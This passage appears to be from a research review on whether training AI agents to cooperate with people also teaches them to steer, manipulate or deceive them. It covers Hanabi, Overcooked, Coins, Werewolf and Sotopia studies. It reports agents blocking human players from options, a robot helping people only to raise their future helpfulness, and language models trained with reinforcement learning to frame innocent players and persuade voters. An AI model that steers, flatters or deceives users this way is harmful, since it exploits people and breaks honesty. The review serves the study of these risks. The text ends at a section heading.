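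They also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on moves from games played by o3. Another language model had rated the possible moves, and reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen3-4B according to those ratings. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, to within about 3 points of o4-mini. Ramesh and colleagues then checked what had carried over to other tasks:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, wins in two sets of 200 games | 61.0% and 60.5% | 73.0% and 71.5% |
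| Questions about events in a very long text | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following precise instructions, at least one success in ten tries | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Competition mathematics, at least one success in ten tries | 73.3% | 73.3% |

In the guessing game, ten copies of the model each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The players can't communicate, and they learn only whether their total was too high or too low. To win, each has to adjust without overreacting, since the others are adjusting too. The improvement shows that some coordination skill carried over from Hanabi. But as in Hanabi, all players get the same reward, so the guessing game doesn't test whether a player would give something up for another. Ramesh and colleagues call the ability to model others' beliefs "a double-edged sword" because it could also help with manipulation.

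### Which partners people like

People might notice qualities in a partner that the score doesn't measure. In a 2021 study of Hanabi, Siu and colleagues found that people preferred a partner that followed hand-written rules to a learned one, without a corresponding difference in score. The study did not settle whether people would ever prefer a learned agent.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports how 241 people rated eight agents as teammates. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, then rated both. The rating combined six statements, including "I trust the bot to do the right thing" and "The bot understands my intentions". Off-belief agents were among the best rated, above the rule-based ones. Other-play received low ratings even though it had one of the best records with a wide range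 of other programs.

The team's score only weakly predicted these ratings. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, the correlation was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation. Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more. Ratings fell by about 9 points on a 35-point scale for each additional percentage point of moves in which an agent discarded a card it should have known was playable. That estimate is an extrapolation, since every agent except the random one made this mistake less than 1% of the time. But people could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses that followed a played card were for cards the agent should have known would fail.

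Siu and colleagues hope to turn such findings into rewards for training. They point out that a strong move can look like a mistake to someone who can't see far enough ahead, and suggest that developers either train agents to avoid such moves or have the moves explained beforehand. An agent trained to avoid them might give up points to keep its partner's trust. It would look considerate, but training would have rewarded it for how its moves look to its partner, not for anything else the partner wants.

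In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent. They rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6. The human partners averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4.

The learned agent's low score is weak evidence about learned agents in general, because this one had trained only with the rule-based agent used in the study, and agents trained with a single partner usually play badly with others. The small gap between the human and the rule-based agent is also hard to interpret, because participants found out whether their partner was human just before giving their ratings.

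Attig and colleagues also asked participants how warm and competent each partner seemed. Ratings of cooperativeness correlated more strongly with perceived competence than with perceived warmth (0.84 versus 0.55 for human partners, and 0.67 versus 0.43 for the learned agent). In a game where all players share a goal, people seem to call a partner cooperative largely because it plays sensibly and they can follow what it is doing.

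### When warmth reflects an agent's payoffs

McKee and colleagues measured the same two impressions in Coins. Under the standard rules, a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2. The researchers gave their agents an orientation of 0° or 45° and made half of them clumsy by replacing 50% of their actions with random ones. The 0° agents took every coin they could, while the 45° agents learned to leave their partner's coins alone.

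People found the 45° agents much warmer in all three experiments (501 participants in total). In the first, 101 people played with all four agents and said which they preferred. Each extra point of warmth, relative to the other agent, roughly doubled the odds of a stronger preference. Greater competence lowered those odds, perhaps because a competent selfish agent takes more of its partner's coins than a less competent one. One participant wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent, while others felt guilty about taking coins from a generous one.

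In the experiment where people could choose to play the next round alone, each extra point of warmth again roughly doubled the odds that they would keep the agent. This choice affected their earnings, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than a rating alone.

Perceived warmth was a good guide to the agents' payoff weights here because of how the game and the training worked. An agent that leaves a partner's coin gives up 1 point and spares the partner a loss of 2. If it weighs payoffs by its angle θ, it will leave the coin only when tan θ is greater than 1/2, or θ is above about 27°. The 0° and 45° agents fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and the human player can see which coins they take. The agents had also trained only with each other, and nothing in their training rewarded them for seeming warm to people.

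Hanabi players share one score, so an egoist and an altruist have the same best policy. If people find one skilled agent warmer than another, the difference can't come from how the agents weigh their partner's payoff. It may come from one agent being easier to predict. A person who always understands an agent's hints may well feel looked after, even if the agent gives clear hints only because they earn more points.

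Training for approval would cause a different problem. McKee and colleagues suggest that people's preferences could become a training objective, but also warn that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Suppose an agent in Coins earned extra reward each time its partner chose another round with it. A purely selfish agent would then leave the partner's coins alone whenever it expected another round to be worth more than the point it gave up. People would rate it as warm, and as long as they could leave, they would be right about how it would treat them.

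Flattery could widen the gap between how warm an agent seems and how it behaves. None of these agents could talk, so they could seem generous only by giving up coins. A language model can praise its partner and still take the coins. None of these studies tested such an agent, so we don't know how far kind words would outweigh lost points. To find out, an experimenter could pair the same Coins policy with either friendly or neutral messages and compare the warmth ratings. To see whether the warmth reflected any concern for the human player, the experimenter could then hide some of the coins from that player, announce that there would be no further rounds, and count how many of the player's coins the agent took.

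## Does learning to model a partner also teach an agent to steer people?

An agent that can predict its partner may adapt to what the partner is about to do, or it may steer the partner into doing something else. Most of the agents in the Overcooked and Hanabi studies adapted. In a few experiments, agents have learned to steer, once with a tactic that did not appear in their training data. Modelling a partner does not seem to be enough for an agent to learn steering. The agent's reward also has to depend on what the partner does, and the agent needs some action that changes the partner's behaviour.

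### When a partner is worth remembering

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent would form a model of its partner without one being built in. Their Overcooked agent was a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state (here, a list of 128 numbers) from one timestep to the next as a kind of memory. The agent was rewarded for delivering soup and, early in training, received small bonuses for useful actions. It received no reward for predicting its partner.

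The partners were programs that could do two jobs, filling pots and serving soup, at different speeds. A partner might pause for one timestep between actions when filling pots and for nine when serving. The agent had an extra action that set its partner's job, and the partner always obeyed.

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared three training conditions. In the full condition, the agent trained with many partners and could assign their jobs. In the single-partner condition, it trained with only one partner. In the no-control condition, it trained with the full range of partners but could not assign their jobs.

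After training, each agent played 20 games with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchens. The researchers recorded the agents' hidden states and trained linear probes on them to predict how fast the partner was at one of the jobs. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained each probe on 16 of the 20 games with a partner and tested it on the other four.

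At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as one would expect, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Accuracy then rose in all three conditions and was highest in the full condition and lowest in the no-control condition. By the end, the probes predicted partners' speeds more accurately even for the agent that had practised with only one partner than for the agent that had practised with many but could not direct them.

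The likely reason is that a fact about the partner is only worth storing if it changes what the agent should do. If the agent can choose the partner's job, it should assign a partner who is fast at filling pots and slow at serving to fill pots. Knowing the partner's strengths is less useful when the agent can't choose. Similarly, when the researchers made the agent faster, it settled on a policy that ignored its partner's abilities, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

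Part of the gap may simply reflect what the agents had a chance to observe, since an agent's hidden state can't hold information it never received. An agent with control can try its partner at both jobs at any time, but in the no-control condition the partner changed jobs only once, halfway through.

An agent can also adapt to a partner's ability without controlling the partner. In a separate experiment, the agent could not see its partner, which only filled pots and varied in how erratically it did so. Agents that had practised with varied partners still averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents that had practised with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

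The agent in the full condition also seemed to use the information the probe detected, which the probe alone could not show. Partners spent more of their time on the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner mid-game for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered.

These results all concern partners' ability. The partners had speeds but no preferences, so probes could not have found a record of what they wanted, and the experiment did not test whether the agent would consider a partner's wishes or welfare. If a human cook were quick with onions but tired of handling them, this agent would still assign that cook onions. The probes in Cross-Environment Co-Play also detected broad skill.

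Mon-Williams and colleagues gave the agent a button that worked every time, and no such button exists for steering people. The agent learned when to press it, so the experiment also doesn't show an agent discovering how to steer.

### Learning to steer from old recordings

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that had to find their own means of influencing real people. Offline reinforcement learning works from a fixed set of recordings, so the agent never experiments on anyone during training. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. The central rule is

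Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the next action and γ is a number slightly below 1 (0.99 in this study) that makes later rewards count for less.

This rule lets the agent combine parts of different recordings. Suppose a soup is worth 40 points if the person delivers it. In some recordings, a player who finds a plate close by picks it up and delivers a soup 20 timesteps later. A situation with a plate near the person is then worth about 40 × 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 33 points. In other recordings, a player who was about to serve drops a plate on the counter and fetches onions instead. The rule passes the 33 points back to putting a plate there. The agent can therefore learn to leave a plate for its partner, although no recording shows anyone doing that on purpose.

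The recordings leave out most of the actions an agent could take, and the agent might badly overrate the missing ones. To counter this, Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that appear rarely or never in the data.

For their first experiment, the researchers recorded 20 long games between people in each of two kitchens. They added five games in which one player earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the other player knowing, which made play more varied and less efficient. They then changed the rules so that a soup counted double in Asymmetric Advantages if the human partner delivered it, and in Forced Coordination if it contained only tomatoes. They didn't need new recordings because they could recalculate the rewards in the old ones under the new rules.

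Ten people played with the resulting agents, completing 30 games of 400 timesteps for each kitchen and method. The baselines included an agent that imitated all the recordings and one that imitated only the ten best games. The offline agent outscored both under the ordinary rules, and by a wider margin under the new rules. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, the offline agent's teams averaged about 220 points when human deliveries counted double, roughly 50% more than the next best method. They also averaged about 165 points with the tomato bonus, around twice as many as other teams.

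In an example game from Hong and colleagues, the agent puts a plate on the counter beside the person and leaves to collect ingredients for the next soup. The person drops the onion they are carrying, takes the plate and serves the soup. We can't tell from a single game how much of the higher score came from this tactic.

### Blocking the onions

Leaving a plate out is a fixed routine that works on most people. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues wanted an agent that would adjust its influence to each person. They trained an encoder, a network that compresses the last four states of the game into eight numbers that can be used to predict the person's next action. These numbers represent the person's current strategy, and the agent chooses its actions based on them and the state of the kitchen.

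In the recordings for this experiment, one player in each pair knew that tomato soups counted double, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. Hong and colleagues did this so that the informed players would try to influence their partners. Anything the agent learned here may therefore have come partly from people's own attempts, whereas nobody in the earlier recordings had demonstrated the plate tactic.

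The agent learned to stand between the person and the onions, but only while the person seemed to be heading for them. Once the person had switched to tomatoes, it went back to cooking. The same ten people played with this agent and with four alternatives, again for 30 games per kitchen and method. An agent that imitated the recordings and an ordinary offline agent did much worse than the new agent. An offline agent that also received the recent history of play, but had no separate encoder, came closer to matching it. The new agent also outperformed an adapted version of an earlier method for influencing other agents.

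To check whether a higher score only meant that the agent was better at cooking, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a scripted partner that always picked up onions, whatever anyone else did. The agents then scored about the same, so the advantage must have come from something that happens with people but not with a partner whose behavior is fixed.

The agent's advantage probably comes from influencing its partner, but the fact that it vanishes with a scripted partner doesn't quite prove this. A scripted partner never changes, so the advantage would also vanish if some people had drifted towards tomatoes on their own and the agent had merely adapted quickly. Testing the agent with a partner that switches ingredients at random, without reacting to the agent, would separate the two explanations.

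Hong and colleagues also found that teams earned more in the last 100 timesteps of a game than in the first 100, which they attribute to the person changing strategy. This is weaker evidence, because the pots start empty and the first soup has to cook, so one would expect a slow start with any partner.

### Was this manipulation?

The answer depends partly on what the players knew. Hong and colleagues write that only the agent knew about the bonus, and that its human partner lacked information about the reward. They do not give the instructions that players received, but Science News Explores reports that nobody told the players about the double points. The players were therefore trying to score without knowing which actions scored best, alongside an agent trained to get them to take those actions.

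Both tactics clearly involve incentive, one of the four elements that Carroll, Chan and colleagues use to analyse manipulation. When only human deliveries earn the bonus, the agent can get it only if the person delivers. The team loses the tomato bonus if onions go in the pot, so the agent also gains by keeping the person away from the onions.

The evidence for intent is stronger for blocking than for placing the plate. One proposed sign of intent is that a system keeps adjusting its behaviour to keep influencing someone, and the blocking agent did adjust, starting and stopping according to where it predicted the person was going. Placing the plate might only be a routine with a high learned value. A researcher could test this by recording people who ignore plates on one counter and take them from another. If an agent trained on those recordings put its plates on the second counter, that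 would suggest that people's reactions were guiding it.

The players could see the plate and the agent standing in their way, but not the reason for either tactic. Overcooked agents get in people's way by accident so often that a player might well have attributed the blocking to clumsiness. A player who realised that the agent was keeping them from the onions, and resented it, would be closer to a victim of coercion than of manipulation.

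The players' teams scored more than they otherwise would have, and scoring was the point of the game, so by that measure nobody was harmed. But the score doesn't measure whether people minded being blocked, and the agent would have blocked them even if they did.

The plate therefore looks like a helpful nudge that the player can ignore, although the player isn't told the reason for it. Blocking is more troubling because it takes an option away. Micah Carroll, who did not take part in the study, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a video game where the agent is trying to help its team. But Carroll said an AI that kept people from places or information could be dangerous even if it was trying to help them. Carroll added that people don't yet have a good way to tell an AI which kinds of influence they accept, for example that it may argue for a strategy but not force it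 on them.

Hong and colleagues give the same warning in their own paper. An agent often knows things that people don't, and it can then coach them. But if the agent is the one that lacks knowledge, especially about what people value, it will push them towards "better" behaviour under the wrong objective. Their example is recommender systems that keep people on social media for longer than is good for them. Hong and colleagues think the next step is to make such agents properly uncertain about their objective.

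Their method could train an agent to influence people for good or bad ends, depending on the reward the developer chooses. They turned recordings of ordinary play into training data for a new goal by changing the reward attached to each game. The same recordings would have worked equally well for training an agent to steer people towards onions or away from the serving hatch, because knowing how people react is useful for any of these goals.

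### Rewarding influence directly

Some researchers now encourage agents to influence their partners. Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that practising with varied partners teaches an agent to tolerate poor teamwork but not to improve it. Their method, influence-based team steering, adds three bonuses to the ordinary score.

The first bonus applies while a pool of five practice teams is being built. At each timestep, the program identifies the action that would most change the positions of players and objects in the kitchen. It then estimates how likely a teammate is to take that action within the next four timesteps, once from the state of the game alone and once with the agent's latest move included. If the agent's move raises the estimate, the agent earns the difference. For example, if the teammate's chance of taking that action rises from 20% to 50% when the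 agent's move is included, the bonus is 0.3 before scaling. The second bonus rewards moves that are unusual for the pool, which keeps the five teams from all playing alike.

The third bonus applies to the agent that will eventually work with people. A network looks at the last 20 timesteps of play and estimates how much the current team resembles each team in the pool. Sheng and Paleja combine these estimates into a quality score:

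quality = sum of (resemblance to each team × how well that team scores)

The agent earns a bonus whenever this number rises over the next ten timesteps. Suppose the pool has two teams, a mediocre one scoring 0.4 and a good one scoring 0.9. If play shifts from 80% mediocre and 20% good to 30% mediocre and 70% good, the number rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the agent earns half the increase, 0.125. Its teammates at this stage are frozen agents from the pool, so it practises steering programs rather than people towards a style of play that has worked before.

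In the human study, ten people played one-on-one with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as a third teammate. Sheng and Paleja report significant gains over both rival methods in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In Pipeline, where players must pass ingredients along a chain, single players averaged 251 points with the steering agent, 217 with an agent trained with a varied pool of partners, and 174 with one trained with generated partners. In the three-player version of Forced Coordination, the averages were 479, 435 and 423.

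Participants knew the rules and the goal but nothing about how any of the agents worked. The study compared scores and did not include a partner that can't be influenced, so we don't know whether the agent changed what people did or was simply better at the game. On a questionnaire, people still trusted the machine teammates less than the human ones.

Two of the side experiments suggest that a shared goal isn't always enough for agents to learn useful influence. In the three-player Pipeline kitchen, a simple hand-written strategy of passing ingredients down the line works well. Two standard methods for training teams on the shared score earned 68% and 63% less. The players' interests were identical and the useful influence was about as simple as it could be, but the agents didn't learn it because an onion passed to a teammate earns nothing until several other steps have gone right. Adding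 the influence bonus to one of these methods raised its average score from 105 to 156.

Sheng and Paleja also tried rewarding handoffs directly, with a bonus each time one player put something down and another picked it up. Some agents passed items back and forth to collect the bonus and made no progress with the soup, while others largely ignored the bonus. The influence bonus worked better, perhaps because it covers any move that prompts a useful follow-up. But it defines "useful" by the state of the kitchen, so an agent would earn just as much for prompting its partner to do something tedious.

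### A robot that makes people more helpful

In *Habits of Virtue*, rules that rewarded cooperation made people more generous. Zahedi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Shaping of Human Prosociality*, built a robot that tries to have a similar effect on the person it plays with.

In the study's online game, a person and a robot each collect their own tokens in a set of rooms. Sometimes one gets trapped, and only the other can open the door, which means interrupting their own work. The robot can choose whether to rescue the person and, when it is trapped itself, whether to make its room flash. Participants received a fixed payment. They were not instructed to help or told whether the two players were on the same side.

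The robot's model was based on data from 540 people who each played five rounds. The odds that a person would help the robot were about ten times as high when the robot helped them. Someone with a 20% chance of helping an unhelpful robot would therefore have about a 72% chance of helping a helpful one. The true effect may differ, because Zahedi and colleagues took the games with a helpful robot from an earlier study and added the games with an unhelpful one later. Flashing had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

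From these games, they fitted a model in which every person is at one of four levels of willingness to help, and the robot's actions can move them up or down. The robot can't observe the level. It keeps a probability for each one, updates these when it sees whether the person helps, and plans ahead to maximise

reward = value of the person's level − cost of the robot's action

Helping and flashing each carry a 15-point penalty. A level is worth e<sup>rx</sup> − e<sup>45r</sup> points per encounter, where x is 45, 48, 56 or 67 from the lowest level to the highest, and the designers choose r. With r = 0.06, the setting in the human test, the four levels are worth 0, 3, 14 and 41 points. With r = 0.04, the highest level is worth only 8.5 points, so a rescue makes up for its penalty only if its effect lasts for several encounters.

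The formula has no term for how much the person benefits from being rescued. Opening the door matters only because it may make the person more willing to help later. If the robot knew a round was the last, it would lose 15 by rescuing the person and gain nothing. The robot is like the employee who compliments a superior to get promoted, and it would fail the test in which the partner is no longer useful.

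Zahedi and colleagues saw this happen when they varied the settings of a simulation with two encounters. The robot usually rescued the person in the first encounter only when r was at least 0.08. With lower values of r or higher costs, it left them in the room.

They then tested the robot with 100 new people over nine rounds and compared it with four simpler strategies. People helped 17 percentage points more often with the planning robot than with one that never helped, and the two players together collected more tokens. Token totals were almost identical with the planning robot and with one that always helped and always flashed, and the eight-point difference in how often people helped could easily be due to chance. Planning mainly let the robot get about the same result with fewer costly actions, so a designer who cared only about the people in the game could have used the robot that always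 helped.

It is hard to say whether the robot's influence left anyone worse off. The people it rescued got out of their rooms, whatever the reason, and being more willing to help is not a harm. Zahedi and colleagues still treat the influence itself as an ethical problem. They recommend telling people that the robot adapts to them, letting them opt out, using the least influence necessary, and keeping logs for later inspection. They also note that they observed only behaviour, so the four levels may not match any motives people would recognise in themselves.

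### By-product or response to reward?

Steering people doesn't appear to follow automatically from modelling a partner. Many agents in Overcooked adapt to their partners' skill without any clear sign of trying to change what their partners do. In the Pipeline kitchen, standard training on a shared score failed to produce even a simple chain of handoffs.

But an agent can also learn to steer people without being rewarded specifically for it. Hong and colleagues gave their agent no bonus for influence. It needed only a reward that depended on the person's choices and data on how people respond to plates and blocked paths. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent led visitors at a science exhibition to cooperate with it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it too did so only to increase its own payoff.

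Agents learn to steer their partners when the reward encourages it and the available actions allow it, and these conditions are common. In every common-payoff game, the agent's reward depends partly on what its partner does, and in most Overcooked kitchens the agent can put things down, stand in doorways and choose which job to leave undone. The usual co-play training therefore probably teaches some influence. It goes unnoticed because both players want the soup, so an agent that steers its partner towards making more of it looks like a good teammate.

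Co-play may also make harmful steering easier to learn later. Mon-Williams and colleagues showed the reverse effect, that the power to direct a partner encourages an agent to model that partner. To test whether co-play makes harmful steering easier to learn, researchers could take one agent that has practised with many partners and another that has practised only with copies of itself, and give both a new reward that they can earn only by getting a partner to act against their own interests. If the agent with varied practice needed far fewer games to learn how, its training as a good teammate would have given it a head start in exploiting people.

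## Do cooperative skills transfer to deception and manipulation?

An agent that has learned to work with people might later deceive them for any of three reasons. First, the skill may have transferred. The agent learned to predict people in order to help them, and that ability is just as useful for deceiving them. Second, a propensity may have transferred. Training left the agent with a tendency to steer people for its own ends, and this tendency persists in new settings where nobody rewards it. Third, neither may have transferred, and training on a new reward taught the agent to manipulate people from scratch, as it would have taught an agent that had never cooperated with anyone.

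Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If skill transfers, developers should be selective about which cooperative skills they train. If motive transfers, they need to change the cooperative training. If the new reward is the cause, they need to fix the reward, because neither of the other steps will help much. Most of the evidence so far points to the reward, but hardly anyone has run an experiment that could detect skill transfer.

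### The dual-use argument

Dafoe and colleagues argue that coercion, which they define as getting something from someone through threats or force, draws on many of the same abilities as cooperation. A negotiator who understands the other side can propose a deal that suits both or work out where the other side is weakest. When interests conflict, a cooperative agent has to send messages that others will believe and spot lies in the messages it receives, and a liar needs both abilities too. An agent that can bind itself to a course of action can make credible threats as well as credible promises.

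Cooperation and coercion are also hard to separate in practice. A contract works partly because each side accepts punishment for breaking it. Competition between groups has plausibly driven many major advances in cooperation, so pitting teams of agents against each other may be a good way to teach teamwork, but it would also train them to beat opponents. Even cooperation without threats can hurt outsiders. Companies that agree to keep prices high may cooperate very well with one another, but their customers pay more as a result.

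Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless suggest that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so the harm falls on people left out, and Dafoe and colleagues think the direct benefits will often outweigh it. They also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone improves. Two chess players who train equally hard remain about as evenly matched as before, but two people who both get better at cooperating are both better off. Finally, they note that large cooperative structures, from multicellular organisms to states, seem to have done better historically than small parasitic ones.

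The chess comparison matters most for AI, but it holds only if both sides improve. Both may improve when two companies each send a capable agent to a negotiation, but not when a chatbot talks to a user, because developers can keep improving the chatbot's ability to influence people while the user's ability to resist stays much the same. The historical argument is weaker because the structures we can study are mostly the ones that won, and a state can flourish at its neighbours' expense.

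Dafoe and colleagues also ask whether researchers could selectively advance skills that help with cooperation more than with coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and commit nobody, which listeners can ignore if they gain nothing from them. Other candidates are trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed, all of which may help honest agents more than liars. They also suggest favouring commitments that bind several parties at once, such as contracts, over devices that let one party bind itself and so make threats.

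They offer these as open questions. The case for cheap talk is incomplete, because the freedom to stop listening protects people only if they notice that listening is harming them.

### Training models on games of hidden roles

Social deduction games seem like a good test of whether cooperative skills transfer to deception, because honest and dishonest players need similar abilities. In Werewolf, a few werewolves hide among villagers, who discuss their suspicions and vote to remove someone. In Avalon, a hidden evil team tries to stop the good team from completing missions.

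Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first trained a model with a reward only for winning. It played one character per game, honest in some games and deceitful in others, with other language models that did not learn. Results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88, where 1 would mean winning every game, but finished at about 0.38. A win depends on what many players say and do, so rewarding only wins gives the model little information about which of its own messages helped.

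The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. The Assassin belongs to the evil team and can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, a player on the good side. A model that always played this role improved steadily when rewarded only for winning. It learned to say very little during the game and focus on the final guess. The Assassin's success depends mostly on reading other players, so winning was a clear enough signal to train that skill.

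Rewards for specific skills worked better. When the researchers rewarded models for naming the hidden teams from a transcript, the accuracy of the small model Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 0.55 to 0.78 in Avalon. To train influence, they had the other players vote on a proposed team, let the model speak once, and then had them vote again. During training, the final vote came to go the model's way 10.6% to 21.3% more often for all five models tested.

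Another task rewarded deceit directly. The model played the Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the werewolf escapes. It chose an innocent player to accuse and earned a reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. DeepSeek-7B got 28.7% better at drawing votes to its chosen victim, and its side's win rate rose by 48.0%. Qwen3-4B gained only 2.1% and 4.1%. These gains came from new learning, driven by a new reward for framing innocent players.

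The influence reward shows how close the skills of honest and dishonest persuasion are. For both sides, it measures whether other players' later decisions move in the intended direction. A villager earns it when others vote against a werewolf, and a werewolf earns it when villagers suspect one another. A developer could turn training in honest persuasion into training in deceit by changing which players the agent is rewarded for casting suspicion on.

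Reading people may also make influence more effective. In an experiment without training, Zhang and colleagues prompted models on the good side to write down their beliefs about the hidden roles, their plans for influencing the others, or both. Qwen3-4B's side won 21% of Werewolf games with neither prompt, 12% with only the influence prompt and 34% with both. A persuasive player who suspects the wrong person leads the group astray. If a manipulator also needs to know whom to target, skill at reading people that it learned through cooperation could help it later.

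Zhang and colleagues came close to testing whether cooperative skills transfer to deception. They trained a model to play the entire good side in nine-player Werewolf, rewarding it for reading other players and influencing them, and its win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. It then won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine different models playing the werewolves, so the skill carried over to new opponents. However, they do not report how the same model plays as a werewolf. If it learned that role much faster than an untrained copy, that would show that the skill had transferred. Its lies as a werewolf still wouldn't be evidence about its motives, because the rules require them.

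The trained model also received better ratings for its play, and its average for overall value rose from 1.43 to 2.52 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as human, but one of their checks treats the language model Qwen3.7-Plus as an evaluator, so some of the ratings probably came from a model.

### What Sotopia-RL rewards

Everyday conversation rarely has such clear sides. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained a model for ordinary social situations in Sotopia, a simulated environment where two language models play characters who bargain, persuade or work together. Each character has a private goal. After a conversation, GPT-4o judged how far the character had achieved its goal and how much each of its remarks had contributed:

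reward for a remark = goal score × contribution

For example, a remark with a contribution of 0.8 in a conversation that scored 9 out of 10 would get 7.2. GPT-4o also rated each remark this way for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge, and the final reward averaged the three ratings after putting them on a common scale. On the full set of situations, the model trained with this reward scored 8.57 for achieving its goals, compared with 7.80 for one trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

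None of the three ratings measures whether a remark is true. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation, and their formula could give such a claim a high reward. The relationship rating might discourage lies that the other character notices, but it does much less to discourage undetected ones.

Rewarding good relationships may not teach a model concern for the other person. On the harder situations, a model trained only on the relationship rating achieved its own goals about as well as one trained only on the goal rating (7.24 and 7.21). A model could learn to get on with people because this helps its character achieve its goals, without giving any weight to the other character's welfare.

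Training also made the model worse at keeping secrets. The Sotopia score for this, where 0 is the best possible, fell from −0.09 for the imitating model to −0.61 for the trained one. This is not a sign of deceit, since giving away secrets makes it harder to deceive. The trained model also used about 77 words per remark, compared with 37, and may simply have been saying too much. Still, the reward covered three other social qualities, and secret-keeping, which it left out, got worse.

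As a safety check, Yu and colleagues tested whether the model wrote toxic text and whether it could answer common-sense moral questions. It did about as well as before training, or slightly better. Neither test gives the model a chance to deceive the person it is talking to, and the researchers acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation. Their results therefore don't show whether either the skill or the motive carried over. Counting false statements in conversations from before and after training would be a simple first step.

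### Persuading without understanding

According to the dual-use argument, a manipulator benefits from understanding its victim. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how much persuasion depends on this understanding. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew how each proposal would affect three things, such as AI safety and the speed of AI development, while the target knew only some of the effects and had its own likes and dislikes.

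The researchers designed the game so that the persuader had to reveal two particular facts to the target and withhold others. Telling the target nothing would fail, and so would telling it everything, because a fully informed target would choose a proposal the persuader didn't want. In half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other half, it had to ask or guess.

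The first target was a bot that always made the best choice for its values, given the information it had, and ignored any other kind of appeal. Later targets were people, first with values the researchers assigned them and then with their own. The table shows how often human persuaders and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
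| Rational bot | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Rational bot | Visible | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 54% | 94% |

When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Yet when the target was a person with assigned values, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game and still succeeded about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the facts revealed in those conversations would have persuaded the rational bot in only 2% of games, so something other than carefully chosen facts must explain o3's success. People may have responded to rhetoric, volunteered what they wanted, or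 gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

When persuaders could not see what their targets knew and valued, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded many games because the target's first choice did not match their values, which left only 43 and 23 games for o3 in those two conditions. Newer models may plan their questions better. Persuasion also did not necessarily hurt anyone, since people with assigned values never chose worse than the bot would have with the same facts, and sometimes chose better.

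In one respect, the experiment weakens the case that cooperative skills transfer to manipulation, because a model that persuades people without first working out what they know and want doesn't need the partner modelling that training alongside humans would teach it. For the same reason, leaving partner modelling out of its training wouldn't make it safe.

Information about the target may still help a great deal. With people who had their own values, o3 succeeded in 94% of games when it could see their survey answers and 43% when it could not. This gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusion rules. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have such information about its users without having to plan how to get it.

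Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether four methods that improve language models' scores on theory-of-mind tests also make the models better at dealing with people. Two of the methods use prompts and two use further training. The models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, though only Llama received all four methods.

With simulated users, none of the methods brought a statistically significant improvement in maths, moral reasoning, coding or document editing. GPT-4o's overall score on the question-answering tasks rose from 83.18% to 83.43% at best. Ratings of its counselling conversations rose slightly, from 7.37 to 7.58 on one benchmark. When 100 people talked to the models about problems such as a job crisis and ranked their replies, they showed no consistent preference for any method.

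Further training also lowered Llama's scores for ethical conduct in counselling, from 5.85 to 5.50 in the worst case on the same benchmark. The prompting methods caused no significant decline, so the drop may not mean that better theory of mind makes a model more manipulative. Training a small model on narrow material may instead have weakened some of its earlier safety training. The study did not test manipulation, but if higher theory-of-mind scores make so little difference to how a model helps people, they are probably a poor guide to how well it could manipulate them.

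### When the partner gives the reward

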